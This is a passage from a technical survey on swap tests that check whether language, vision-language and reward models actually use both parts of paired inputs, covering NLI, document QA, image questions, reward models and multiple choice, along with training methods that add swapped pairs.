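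Changing the label words is an easier alternative to the new dataset. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* does this so that a model can learn the answers only from the prompt. In NLI, the instruction could define three arbitrary words as the labels, so a memorized "contradiction" would no longer be a valid reply. This tests memory less strictly than a new dataset would, because a capable model could recall the old label and translate it into the new one.

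Tests should use several random sets of demonstrations. The two scores for GPT-3 with three tuples differ by 4.2 points, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 3 points between reruns, although two values give only a very rough estimate. Averaging over ten sets would reduce the standard error to about 1 point. The order of the labels should vary between sets so that recency bias doesn't always favor the same label.

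Four versions, three numbers of tuples, ten sets and two datasets make 240 few-shot runs, plus two zero-shot runs. If about 660 items count in each run, five swaps per item would require about a million queries, and one swap about 400,000. Testing only the first tuple, where most of GPT-3's fall occurred, would reduce the one-swap total to about 136,000 short queries, which is manageable for a small open model.

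Elazar and colleagues could still test this for GPT-3 without access to the model. They collected its answers to the original pairs, so if they kept them, they could count how often it answered "neutral" with and without demonstrations. A large drop, say from 75% to 35%, would make the change in label use the leading explanation, while almost no change would count heavily against it. At present it seems the most likely of the four explanations, because it accounts for both the higher accuracy and the lower attentiveness on MNLI and doesn't require the model to learn anything new about the task from three examples.

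## Applying the swap test to current language models

People usually give a current language model something like a contract or a photo with a question, and it replies in sentences rather than choosing among three labels. The inputs are still paired, but CAT relies on a fixed set of labels, which free text doesn't have. An evaluator has to decide which part to swap, what a model that uses both parts should then answer, and how to recognize that answer in free text.

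The hardest part is deciding which answer to expect after a swap. One way is to instruct the model to decline when the two parts don't belong together, which makes declining the default label. Another is to choose a replacement that makes a different, known answer correct.

| Use | Part to swap | Expected answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | premise | the hypothesis doesn't follow |
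| Questions about a document | document | the document doesn't answer the question |
| Questions about an image | image, or one object in it | whatever is true of the new image |
| Scoring a response to a prompt | prompt | the response that suits the new prompt wins, if either does |
| Multiple choice | question | the option that answers the new question |

### Scoring free text

Comparing strings doesn't work, because a model can give the same answer in different words. The simplest way to detect that a model has declined to answer is to search its output for phrases from a list. *UniKnow* (2025) uses 19 phrases, including "unknown", "not sure", "debate" and "irrelevant". This method misses a refusal like "The passage doesn't mention her profession", which contains none of the phrases, and wrongly flags a correct answer about a presidential debate.

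*AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a second language model to judge whether a reply abstains. The judge's instructions are to count a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough doubt or points out a problem with the question, but not if it simply answers the question as written. This method handles unusual wording better, but the judge may make errors, so someone should check a sample by hand.

A third option is to have the tested model state whether it is answering or abstaining. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), every reply has a decision field containing "answer" or "abstain", followed by the answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and the reasoning. A program can read the decision directly, but it should check that the answer field is empty when the model abstains.

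In a swap test, it helps to record whether the model repeated its old answer, declined, gave a new answer that fits the replacement, or gave a new answer that doesn't. Recording only whether it declined is too coarse.

### Inference with a random premise

A model may label a hypothesis as entailed because it already rates it as true, regardless of the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested for this with the Levy/Holt dataset. The dataset's test set has 1,784 pairs of short statements, each pair about the same two things, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of them. In one pair, the premise is that George Bush was the Governor of Texas and the hypothesis is that he is a politician from Texas.

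McKenna and colleagues kept the names and replaced the rest of the premise with a random predicate that takes the same types of names. The new premise might be that Bush resided in Texas, which doesn't entail the hypothesis that he was a politician, so the expected answer is "not entailed". They also asked each model, without any premise, whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They used the reply to estimate whether the hypothesis was attested, meaning that the training text probably supports it.

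They tested LLaMA-65B, PaLM-540B and text-davinci-003, which they call GPT-3.5. The last is the model that Elazar and colleagues call GPT-3. All prompts had four demonstrations with explanations. The table shows how often text-davinci-003 answered "entailment", in percent:

| Hypothesis | Original premise | Random premise |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | 77.6 | 41.3 |
| Not attested | 63.6 | 18.8 |

With a random premise, the model was 2.2 times as likely to affirm an attested hypothesis as an unattested one. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Because LLaMA and PaLM were trained only on general text, McKenna and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from pretraining.

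The same figures show that text-davinci-003 did use the premise. For attested hypotheses, at most 41.3 of every 77.6 "entailment" answers could have stayed the same after the swap, so at least 47% changed. For the other hypotheses, at least 70% changed. These percentages are lower limits on the model's attentiveness, as CAT defines it.

The labels are less certain than after CAT's random swaps because the new premise still concerns the same people and places. When McKenna and colleagues inspected the new pairs, 86.6% were clearly not entailments, 9.6% were entailments, and 3.8% were undecided. A perfect model would answer "entailment" for roughly a tenth of them. These entailments could explain the whole gap between 41.3% and 18.8% only if nearly all of them involved attested hypotheses and only a minority of the pairs had such hypotheses.

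Attested hypotheses may also differ from others in ways unrelated to memory. McKenna and colleagues therefore changed the names in both statements of the original pairs, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Text-davinci-003 recognized 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders such as "location X", 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. McKenna and colleagues take this as evidence that models use names to retrieve memorized information.

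Some of the loss may simply come from the oddness of the new statements. One claims that Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples, and a model may be less likely to affirm something so odd. But oddness alone doesn't easily explain why common names caused a larger loss than rare ones. More training text about Helsinki could make a model less likely to affirm the claim, in which case its answer would again depend on the hypothesis itself rather than on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

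Telling text-davinci-003 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. When given a random premise, it still affirmed 39.0% of attested hypotheses and 17.6% of the others.

McKenna and colleagues found a second bias that a swap test would miss. Entailments often go from a specific word to a more common and general one, as from "sprint" to "run". When names were replaced with placeholders and the premises were random, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly if the premise had the rarer predicate. A swap test would count a model that compares word frequencies as attentive, just as it would a model that only matches words.

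The biases make a large difference to performance on ordinary pairs, but the size of the effect depends on the dataset and the model. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, text-davinci-003 scored 85.0 on Levy/Holt pairs where attestation points to the correct label and 10.8 on pairs where it points to the wrong one. On RTE-1, the first version of RTE, PaLM scored 87.1 on the first kind of pair and 83.4 on the second.

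*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) repeated this comparison and found an even larger gap for GPT-3.5, with scores of 82.04 and 0.00. McKenna and colleagues also report a substantial drop for GPT-4. But neither result involves swapping a premise, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the random-premise test on a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Questions about a supplied document

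Suppose a company's chatbot has to answer from the staff handbook. A natural test is to replace the handbook with an unrelated document and check whether the chatbot says it can't find the answer. If it gives the same answer as before, it may have ignored the document, or it may have searched the document, found nothing and answered from memory. Many users would welcome an answer from memory unless the instructions forbid it.

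A closed-book run, in which the model gets the question but no document, helps to separate these cases. The 2026 abstention study includes one alongside four kinds of context, each with five passages. The context either supports the answer, supports it in degraded form, lacks it, or misleads the model. A model should answer when given the first two kinds and abstain when given the others.

Here is an invented example of how the closed-book run changes the interpretation. A model answers 500 questions correctly with the right document. It then gets an unrelated one:

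| Questions | Declines | Repeats the old answer | Gives another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 it can answer without a document | 45 | 150 | 5 |
| 300 it can't | 285 | 0 | 15 |

The model declines 95% of the time on the 300 questions where it needed the document, but only 66% of the time overall. When it fails to decline, it is mostly answering from memory, which a clearer instruction might prevent.

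In the closed-book run, the evaluator should ask the model for its best guess. Otherwise a cautious model may decline questions it could have answered, and the evaluator would wrongly list them as unknown to the model.

Editing the document is more informative for questions the model can already answer from memory. In the misleading condition of the abstention study, a program replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. A model that gives the planted answer used the passage, while one that gives the true answer probably used memory. The correct response in the study is to abstain, and the study finds, as its title states, that prompting for abstention fails. The ideal response is different in a test of attentiveness, because a model that repeats the planted answer is using its document, even though it is misleading the user.

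A model that declines to answer too often can also seem to be using the document. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a Japanese and English benchmark for answering from retrieved documents, measures how often models decline questions that they could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate, 0.259, compared with 0.213 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.120 for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. If a model declined a quarter of all questions at random, it would also decline a quarter of the swapped ones without using the documents at all. A fair test compares how often the model declines with the right document and with the wrong one.

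Claude Sonnet 4 was also among the best at declining when it should, and it caught every case of contradictory evidence, where many other models relied on a single source. When the evidence was insufficient, many models gave plausible answers that the documents didn't support. Insufficient evidence is harder to handle than an unrelated document because a text on the right topic gives the model material for an answer. A model that passes with a random document may still fail when the handbook covers parental leave but not the particular rule asked about.

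### Questions about images

On some image benchmarks, models keep most of their accuracy after losing most of the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) ran open models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. They deleted a random 75% of the image tokens, the pieces of visual information the language model receives. Accuracy fell by only about 3% for two of the models, Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

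That doesn't show the models ignore images. A baseball glove may still be recognizable from a quarter of the tokens, and each token may already contain information from its neighbors. When Lan and colleagues removed the image entirely, all seven models dropped to near chance.

Their more informative experiments changed only the object in the question. They took pictures that contain the object and blacked out its exact outline, covered it with a black rectangle, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often the models still answered "yes", in percent. The first three columns are for POPE:

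| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Rectangle over object | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

The results for blacked-out objects are hard to interpret, because a black shape with the outline of a glove is fairly good evidence of a glove. A rectangle hides the outline but leaves the player and the field in view, so the glove could well be behind it. Replacing the object with a different one removes this ambiguity, because "no" is then the right answer. The replacement results also show that Qwen3-VL-8B is much better at noticing a different object than the 84% suggests.

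Still, a yes rate of 27% to 63% is far too high if the replacements worked. The models presumably rely on the rest of the scene, much as an NLI model might rely on a topic that both sentences share. Swapping in a random photo would change the scene too, and probably give better scores. Both tests are useful. An error under the local swap reveals reliance on context, and one under the random swap suggests that the model hardly uses the image.

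Expecting a yes rate of zero again relies on the label-flip assumption, here that the generator removed every trace of the object and didn't draw another one. Checking 50 images by hand would give a ceiling for the score.

Lan and colleagues also let the models answer "unknown". With no image at all, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. When heavy noise covered the image, Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of the questions and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81%, but the other models mostly kept answering. Evaluators who expect models to decline after an image swap should first check that the models can decline in clear cases, such as when the image is missing.

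Removing the image has a larger effect when the questions are open-ended. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) asked each question in several phrasings, with and without its image. Six open-weight models answered the basic phrasing correctly 40% to 69% of the time with the image and 5% to 9% without it. The paper concludes that these questions can't be answered from the text alone. This is plausible, but a refusal and a wrong guess both count as incorrect, so a model that could have given the usual answer but declined to guess without an image would also score zero. Substituting a different image would avoid this problem but would require new correct answers.

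For that test, the replacement should be a picture for which people gave a different answer to the same question. With a random picture, the old answer can still be correct, as the hand check of VQA 2.0 showed.

Long answers raise a further problem because a model may depend on the image for some words and not for others. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, swapped image information inside the model while it was writing. When they did this before the model had stated the attribute in question, such as a color, its answer moved towards the substituted content. Cutting off the image at that stage lowered accuracy. The effect depended on whether the model had already had access to the image while processing the question, even when the words written so far were the same. An ordinary swap changes the image from the start, so it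 measures the total effect but not when it occurs. Osaka and colleagues' method can show when it occurs, but it requires access to the model's internal states.

### Reward models and the prompt they are supposed to read

A reward model scores a response to a given prompt. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, so if the reward model ignores the prompt, the chatbot could learn to write responses that look good in general but don't do what the user asked.

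The usual training method makes this possible. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer y1 to y2:

P(y1 preferred | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training widens the reward gap between the preferred response and the other one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. A model can therefore learn which response won from the responses alone, just as it can learn a label from a hypothesis that gives the label away.

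Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model that did very well on benchmarks, by pairing the same two responses with other prompts from the dataset. The gaps between the two responses' rewards stayed centered around their original values. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model's preferences depend mostly on the responses, not the prompt.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. The pairs came from datasets used to train the model, so it may have memorized which response won. More importantly, a random prompt has no default label. Suppose two responses explain how to file a tax return and score 5 and 3. If the new prompt is about baking bread, both responses are useless, and a model could reasonably lower each score by 4. The scores would then be 1 and −1, so the gap would still be 2 even though the model used the new prompt.

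An evaluator should therefore record the scores as well as the gap. If both scores fall and the gap remains, the model uses the prompt to assess relevance but may not use it to choose between two relevant responses. If neither score changes much, the model is probably ignoring the prompt.

Mao and colleagues also propose a way to split a gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. The prompt-free part g is the number that satisfies

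E[σ(r(x′, y1) − r(x′, y2) − g)] = 1/2

where the average is over prompts x′ that could have led to these two responses. A binary search finds g, since the left side falls as g rises. If three equally likely prompts give gaps of 3, 2 and 1, for example, g is 2. For the prompt with a gap of 3, the remaining 1 point depends on the prompt. Prompts that are more likely to produce the responses count for more, so a question about bread would hardly affect a pair about taxes. This makes the measure more relevant to normal use than random swaps, but it requires estimates of those probabilities, and Mao and colleagues warn that a simple sum may not suit every reward model.

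A swap is easier to interpret if the new prompt makes a particular response correct. *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four responses in different styles and has a language model write a separate prompt to fit each one. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, which calls for a terse, formal response. Another asks for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop, which calls for a chatty one. A reward model that ignored the prompt would favor the same response every time and be right for one prompt in four.

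Three open Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters averaged 65% to 70%. A model that ignored the prompt would score 25% if a correct answer means ranking the right response first of four, or 50% if it means winning comparisons between two responses. Either way, the Skywork models use the prompt to some extent but often score a style that the user didn't ask for higher than the one they did.

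*Omni-Reward* (2025) reports a related result for general models acting as judges. It first recorded which response each judge preferred without any criteria, then supplied criteria. When the correct choice under the criteria conflicted with the judge's first preference, accuracy was 26.32% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this drop may come from harder items rather than from judges keeping their first preference, since items on which a judge and the human annotators disagree are likely to be harder.

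The most complete set of prompt swaps comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*. They score each response again under

- a fixed instruction such as "Please respond.",
- four random prompts, and four of nearly the same length as the original,
- the four most similar prompts in the dataset,
- three prompts for a related task,
- three paraphrases of the original prompt.

The paraphrases are a useful control that CAT lacks. They show how much a score changes when only the wording changes, and any effect of a real swap should be larger than that. The same control would work for premises and documents.

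If the average score drops over many random swaps, the drop must come from how the prompt and the response fit together. A bonus c(x) that the reward model adds for certain kinds of prompt can't explain it, because a swap changes that bonus by c(x′) − c(x), which averages out to about zero.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt. Their scorers included two recent commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which rated each response ten times. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, the between-prompt share was 0.60 for Sonnet and 0.55 for Haiku, compared with 0.26 for human ratings. Replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction changed the two models' shares by less than 0.06.

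This is not evidence that the judges ignored the prompt, because responses to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, so their scores can cluster even if the judge never sees the prompt. Agreement with human ratings is a better guide to whether the judges used the prompt. With the original prompts, average model scores and average human ratings had a correlation across prompts of between 0.40 and 0.58. Under the fixed instruction, the correlation was close to zero, between −0.03 and 0.15.

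Even after ten ratings were averaged, the two commercial judges had ties in 27% and 36% of the pairs. A test of whether a swap changes a judge's preference therefore has to count ties separately. Otherwise, the program's tie-breaking rule could determine whether a shift from a clear preference to a tie counts as a change.

A reward model that depends strongly on the prompt isn't necessarily useful. In a comparison of nine scorers, the one whose scores dropped most when responses were paired with the wrong prompts was not the best at selecting helpful responses from a mixed pool. That scorer and two others chosen by different criteria were 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best scorer on a scale from 0 to 4.

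Deleting the prompt is a weaker test than swapping it here too. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question from reasoning problems generally changed reward models' scores less than cutting parts of the solution, and concluded that the question matters less than the reasoning. But a full solution often reveals the question, so a reward model may have inferred it.

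### Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

The same thing can happen with multiple-choice tests. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues (2024) gave language models the answer options without the question. The models did significantly better than the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and larger models tended to do better than smaller ones.

One explanation is that correct options contain stylistic clues, as MNLI hypotheses do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that more capable models may exploit these clues more. But the options can also reveal the question. If they are Oslo, Bergen, Stockholm and Copenhagen, the question was probably about the capital of Norway, because only Oslo is both a capital and in Norway. Guessing this takes knowledge and some reasoning, and larger models should be better at it.

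Neither explanation implies that a model ignores the question when it is given one. A model that guessed Oslo from the options alone may well answer Copenhagen when the question asks for the capital of Denmark. Srikanth and Rudinger made the same point about hypothesis-only baselines, and it holds even though the same model is now tested both with and without the question.

A swap test can check whether a model that scores well from the options alone also uses the question. The evaluator takes the items the model gets right from the options alone, keeps the options and writes a new question for each that makes a different option correct. If the model switches to that option, it is using the question. If it keeps its first choice, the high score from the options alone is a real concern. A random question usually won't work, because it may have no correct answer among the options, as when a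 question about photosynthesis is paired with four cities. Adding "none of these" would give such questions a correct answer, but it should be among the options from the start.

Choices-only accuracy is still useful for judging a benchmark. Balepur and colleagues recommend reporting it as a stronger alternative to the majority baseline. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark of questions about images, includes one run without the image and another without the question. The second run keeps the image and the answer options, so it measures how well a model can answer from those two alone.

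### Gaps for the newest models

The evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 is uneven. The image experiments of Lan and colleagues cover only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* ran its no-image control only on open-weight models, so neither result may hold for the leading commercial systems. For reward models, the *Poolwise* results include current commercial judges, but the clustering figures do not directly measure how often a preference stays the same under a new prompt.

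For documents, the studies mostly test whether models notice that relevant-looking text is wrong or lacks the answer. This is closer to real use than swapping in a random document, but it doesn't show how often a current model would fail that easier test. The effect of demonstrations is also untested in all of these uses. McKenna and colleagues gave every model four demonstrations in their random-premise experiments, so even for text-davinci-003 their results can't show whether demonstrations made the model rely more on memory.

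Of the missing tests, the random-premise test would take the least compute. Each of the 1,784 Levy/Holt pairs requires one query with the original premise, one with a random premise and one with the hypothesis alone. That makes 5,352 short queries, or 8,920 if the first two are run both with and without demonstrations. Since the dataset has long been public, an evaluator should add some pairs about recent events and invented names that can't be in the model's training data.

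## Making an inattentive model use both parts

Researchers can train a model on the same kind of swapped pairs that CAT uses to test it. Elazar and colleagues did this on MNLI with two models that had scored poorly, a fine-tuned T5-large and GPT-3 with demonstrations. Both became more attentive, but GPT-3 lost 11 points of accuracy, and it is unclear whether either model got better at comparing a premise with a hypothesis.

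### Adding swapped pairs

For each training pair whose label is not the default, a program makes a new pair by keeping x2 and taking x1 from another, randomly chosen training pair. It gives the new pair the default label and adds it to the training set alongside the original. For example, if the premise "The other men shuffled." and the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around." are labeled entailment, the program might add a pair with the premise "The dog barked.", the same hypothesis and the label neutral.

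If a training set has 100,000 pairs for each of the three labels, the 200,000 entailments and contradictions each produce one new neutral pair. The set grows by two thirds, from 300,000 pairs to 500,000, and the share of neutral pairs rises from a third to 60%.

The new pairs also weaken the clues in the hypotheses. Suppose "nobody" appears in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 900 are contradictions, 50 are entailments and 50 are neutral. The program adds 950 neutral pairs, so 1,000 of the 1,950 pairs with "nobody" are now neutral. In general, if a share q of the hypotheses with some feature was neutral before, the share afterwards is

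1 / (2 − q)

This is always at least half, so a model given only the hypotheses in the enlarged set can't beat one that always answers "neutral".

### The two trials on MNLI

For GPT-3, Elazar and colleagues added the swapped pairs to the prompt as demonstrations. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, ordinary fine-tuning | 89.3 | 71.5 |
| T5-large, swapped pairs added | 89.3 | 99.7 |
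| GPT-3, three balanced tuples | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-3, four tuples, half the demonstrations neutral | 78.1 | 69.3 |
| GPT-3, three tuples with swapped pairs added | 66.4 | 76.7 |

T5-large now keeps its answer after 0.3% of swaps, down from 28.5%. The drop apparently didn't come from answering "neutral" more often in general, since that would probably have lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pairs.

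With swapped demonstrations in its prompt, GPT-3 gained 10.5 points of attentiveness and lost 11 points of accuracy compared with a prompt of three balanced tuples. But the swapped demonstrations are all neutral, and more neutral examples might raise attentiveness even without swaps. The prompt with four tuples controls for this, because half of its demonstrations are neutral but none are swapped. Compared with that prompt, the swapped pairs raised attentiveness by 7.4 points and lowered accuracy by 11.7.

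The control isn't exact. If the prompt followed the same rule as the training set, its nine demonstrations became 15, and 60% of them were neutral. The 7.4-point gain is also not much larger than the unexplained 4.2-point gap between the paper's two scores for three balanced tuples.

Leaving out the demonstrations also raises attentiveness and lowers accuracy. The swapped pairs reversed 39% of the drop in attentiveness caused by three ordinary tuples, but also 46% of the gain in accuracy.

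There are at least two possible reasons for the lost accuracy. GPT-3 may have needed more evidence before choosing a non-neutral label, and therefore labeled real entailments and contradictions neutral. Or it may have inferred from the prompt that the sentences in a neutral pair are unrelated, and therefore chose another label for ordinary neutral pairs, whose sentences share a topic. The first would increase the share of neutral answers on ordinary pairs and the second would reduce it, but Elazar and colleagues don't report that share.

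### Comparing sentences or detecting unrelated ones

The training and test swaps contain different sentences but come from the same procedure. In both, an unrelated premise means the label is neutral, and a model can learn that rule without getting better at inference.

A program could first check whether two sentences share a topic, answer "neutral" if they don't, and guess the label from the hypothesis alone if they do. Its attentiveness would be close to 100%, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs would be about that of a hypothesis-only model, which is 61.2% for T5-large. The enlarged training set does little to prevent this strategy, because clues in the hypothesis still predict the label just as well among related pairs. For example, 900 of the 1,000 original hypotheses with "nobody" are still contradictions.

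T5-large is far more accurate than this program, so it must use the premise for more than a topic check. But it already did so before the extra training. That training raised attentiveness to almost 100% and left accuracy the same, which is what we would expect if it had only added a topic check to the old model.

A model that had become better at comparing sentences might also show no gain in accuracy, because the clues in MNLI's development set usually point to the right label. The two results for T5-large fit either possibility. Swapping the hypothesis instead of the premise wouldn't help tell them apart, since that also pairs two unrelated sentences.

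A topic check can still be useful. Search results are often irrelevant, so T5-large's improvement may be enough for a system that compares claims with them.

### Random premises in earlier NLI training

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, had already trained NLI models with random premises, and they tested the models on other datasets instead of on swaps. Their method doesn't use a default label. It keeps the old label of a swapped pair and discourages the model from encoding the clues that predict it:

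1. Replace the premise in some of the training pairs with a random one, but keep the label.
2. Train the classifier to predict that label, which it can only do from clues in the hypothesis.
3. Reverse the resulting update to the hypothesis encoder, the part of the network that turns the hypothesis into numbers, so that it learns to leave those clues out.
4. Don't update the premise encoder on these pairs.

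The method comes from asking how well the label y and hypothesis H predict the premise P, instead of how well P and H predict y. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

Belinkov and colleagues treat the middle term as constant. Maximizing the rest means predicting the label well from both sentences together and badly from the hypothesis alone. They use the random premises to estimate the last term.

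The first experiment used artificial data in which a premise entails a hypothesis if they start with the same letter. In the training set, every entailed hypothesis also ended in "c". An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and failed on a test set without it, but the new method reached 100% accuracy with strong enough settings.

The results on real data were much less consistent. When a recurrent network was trained on SNLI and tested on twelve other datasets, the method improved accuracy on only five, shown in the first five rows of the table. The last two rows are examples of datasets on which it did worse.

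| Test set | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Change with random premises (points) | Change on SNLI for the same model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.6 | +31.1 | −8.9 |
| ADD-ONE-RTE | 66.2 | +17.3 | −49.6 |
| SPR | 52.5 | +12.9 | −14.0 |
| FN+ | 50.9 | +6.2 | −0.4 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 38.5 | +4.7 | −8.9 |
| MNLI, matched | 45.9 | −2.1 | −8.9 |
| SNLI-hard | 68.0 | −12.4 | – |

The gain on ADD-ONE-RTE looks doubtful. That model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 84.2% to 34.6%, about the same as always choosing SNLI's most common label. A model that gives nearly every pair the same label could score well on a dataset where that label is very common.

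SNLI-hard consists of the SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that had learned to rely on the premise should have improved there. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that even these items may contain clues, which is possible but doesn't easily explain a loss of 12 points. They also chose the method's settings separately for each test set, in most cases using labeled examples from the same dataset, which someone who doesn't know where a model will be used couldn't do.

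A second method in the paper uses a hypothesis-only classifier instead of random premises. It improved accuracy on nine of the twelve sets, usually by less than 2 points, and lowered SNLI accuracy by an average of only 1.1 points.

### Random images and the VQA-CP test

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, applied a similar idea to images. They paired each question Q with a random image I′ and trained the model to give the original answer A a low probability. The training loss was

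L = L_vqa + α × average of P(A | Q, I′)

where L_vqa is the ordinary loss for answering questions and α sets the strength of the penalty. If a model still confidently answers "green" when the question is about grass and the image shows a kitchen, the second term is large.

On VQA-CP, where training and test questions have different common answers, accuracy rose from 41.5% to 57.6%, but the gain varied widely by question type. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.5% on yes/no questions, from 13.6% to 29.9% on questions about numbers, and only from 48.2% to 50.0% on all other questions.

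Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, explain how such a pattern can arise without better use of the image. For each type of question, the common answers in VQA-CP's training set are roughly the rare ones in its test set. If the answer to most training questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes", the answer to most such test questions is "no". Penalizing the original answer on random images mostly penalizes "yes" for these questions, so the model leans towards "no", which is usually right in the test set.

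They trained a model with nearly the same penalty and also tested a program that ignores both the image and the details of the question. The program looks only at the question's first few words and guesses at random, favoring answers that were rare in training. They held out 8,000 training questions to measure accuracy on ordinary data:

| Method | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other | Held-out training questions |
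|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 64.7 |
| Random images, penalty weight 5 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| Random images, penalty weight 12 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 | 54.2 |
| Inverted guessing | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 |

With the stronger penalty, the model gained 16.6 points on the test and lost 10.5 on the held-out questions. Its yes/no accuracy was about the same as that of inverted guessing. Teney and colleagues see signs of real improvement on the "other" questions with the weaker penalty, but the effect is much smaller than the overall scores suggest. Accuracy on these questions rose by 2 points on the test and fell by 2.3 on the held-out set.

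Zhu and colleagues did measure ordinary accuracy, which rose slightly, from 63.5% to 63.7%. But they did so after retraining the model on VQA v2, the dataset from which VQA-CP comes. Opposite answers are more evenly balanced in VQA v2, so a model gains or loses less by inverting them. Teney and colleagues' model with the stronger penalty lost only 2.7 points when they evaluated it that way. Much of Zhu and colleagues' gain on yes/no questions therefore probably also came from the way the test was built, although nobody seems to have measured their model on held-out VQA-CP questions.

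CAT is vulnerable to the same problem. The right answer after a swap is nearly always the default label, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model uses both parts if it was trained on pairs that follow this pattern.

### Large models trained on mismatched contexts

Recent work on larger models applies similar training to documents. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods for changing how language models use a supplied text, including fine-tuning on a mix of relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and empty contexts. When the text is irrelevant, their score counts an answer as correct if it matches the one the model gives without any text. A model trained to decline in such cases, as it would be with a default label, would score badly.

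After fine-tuning, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters matched an untuned one with 32 billion on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions answered from Wikipedia. The irrelevant paragraphs in this test come from the same Wikipedia page as the right one, which makes it harder than a random swap. But Hagström and colleagues found that most of the seven methods struggled to handle all types of context, and many did better on simple synthetic data than on realistic examples.

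The proportion of mismatched text in training can matter too. In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025), fine-tuning helped models resist inappropriate text when its share stayed the same as in training. When the share changed, the models got much worse, and sometimes did worse than untuned ones. Fine-tuning that works with one mixture of swapped and ordinary text may therefore fail with another.

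*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models reasoned at less length when the prompt contained irrelevant text. To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text added. The model's reasoning on math problems returned almost to its normal length, but it still performed worse with the irrelevant text than without it.

For images, *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) trains models on pairs of good and corrupted images. Its test questions are about unexpected images, such as a ring-shaped soccer ball, and each question comes with a distracting fact. Because the test differs from the training data, a gain on it would be better evidence than a gain on more corrupted images.

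### Tests for a repaired model

A repaired model should pass tests in which noticing that two parts are unrelated doesn't give away the answer. For NLI, these are the most useful:

| Test | What a good repair should achieve |
|---|---|
| Hand-edited premises on the same topic, as in contrast sets | More correct answers than the unrepaired model, especially when the label changes between entailment and contradiction |
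| Same-topic swaps that people have labeled | Correct answers even where the label is not neutral |
| Premise and hypothesis exchanged within a pair | Contradictions stay contradictions, but most entailments don't stay entailments |
| HANS, for reliance on word overlap | Better accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, without a loss on the entailed ones |
| A dataset with different clues, such as WANLI | No loss of accuracy, and ideally a gain |
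| Ordinary pairs, scored separately for each label | No rise in entailments and contradictions wrongly called neutral |

The exchange test, from *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (2018), swaps the premise and hypothesis. This moves the words that workers wrote for a particular label into the premise, where a model that relies on clues in the hypothesis won't find them. Two sentences that can't both be true contradict each other in either order, so contradictions are easy to score. Someone has to check entailments by hand, because some hold in both directions.

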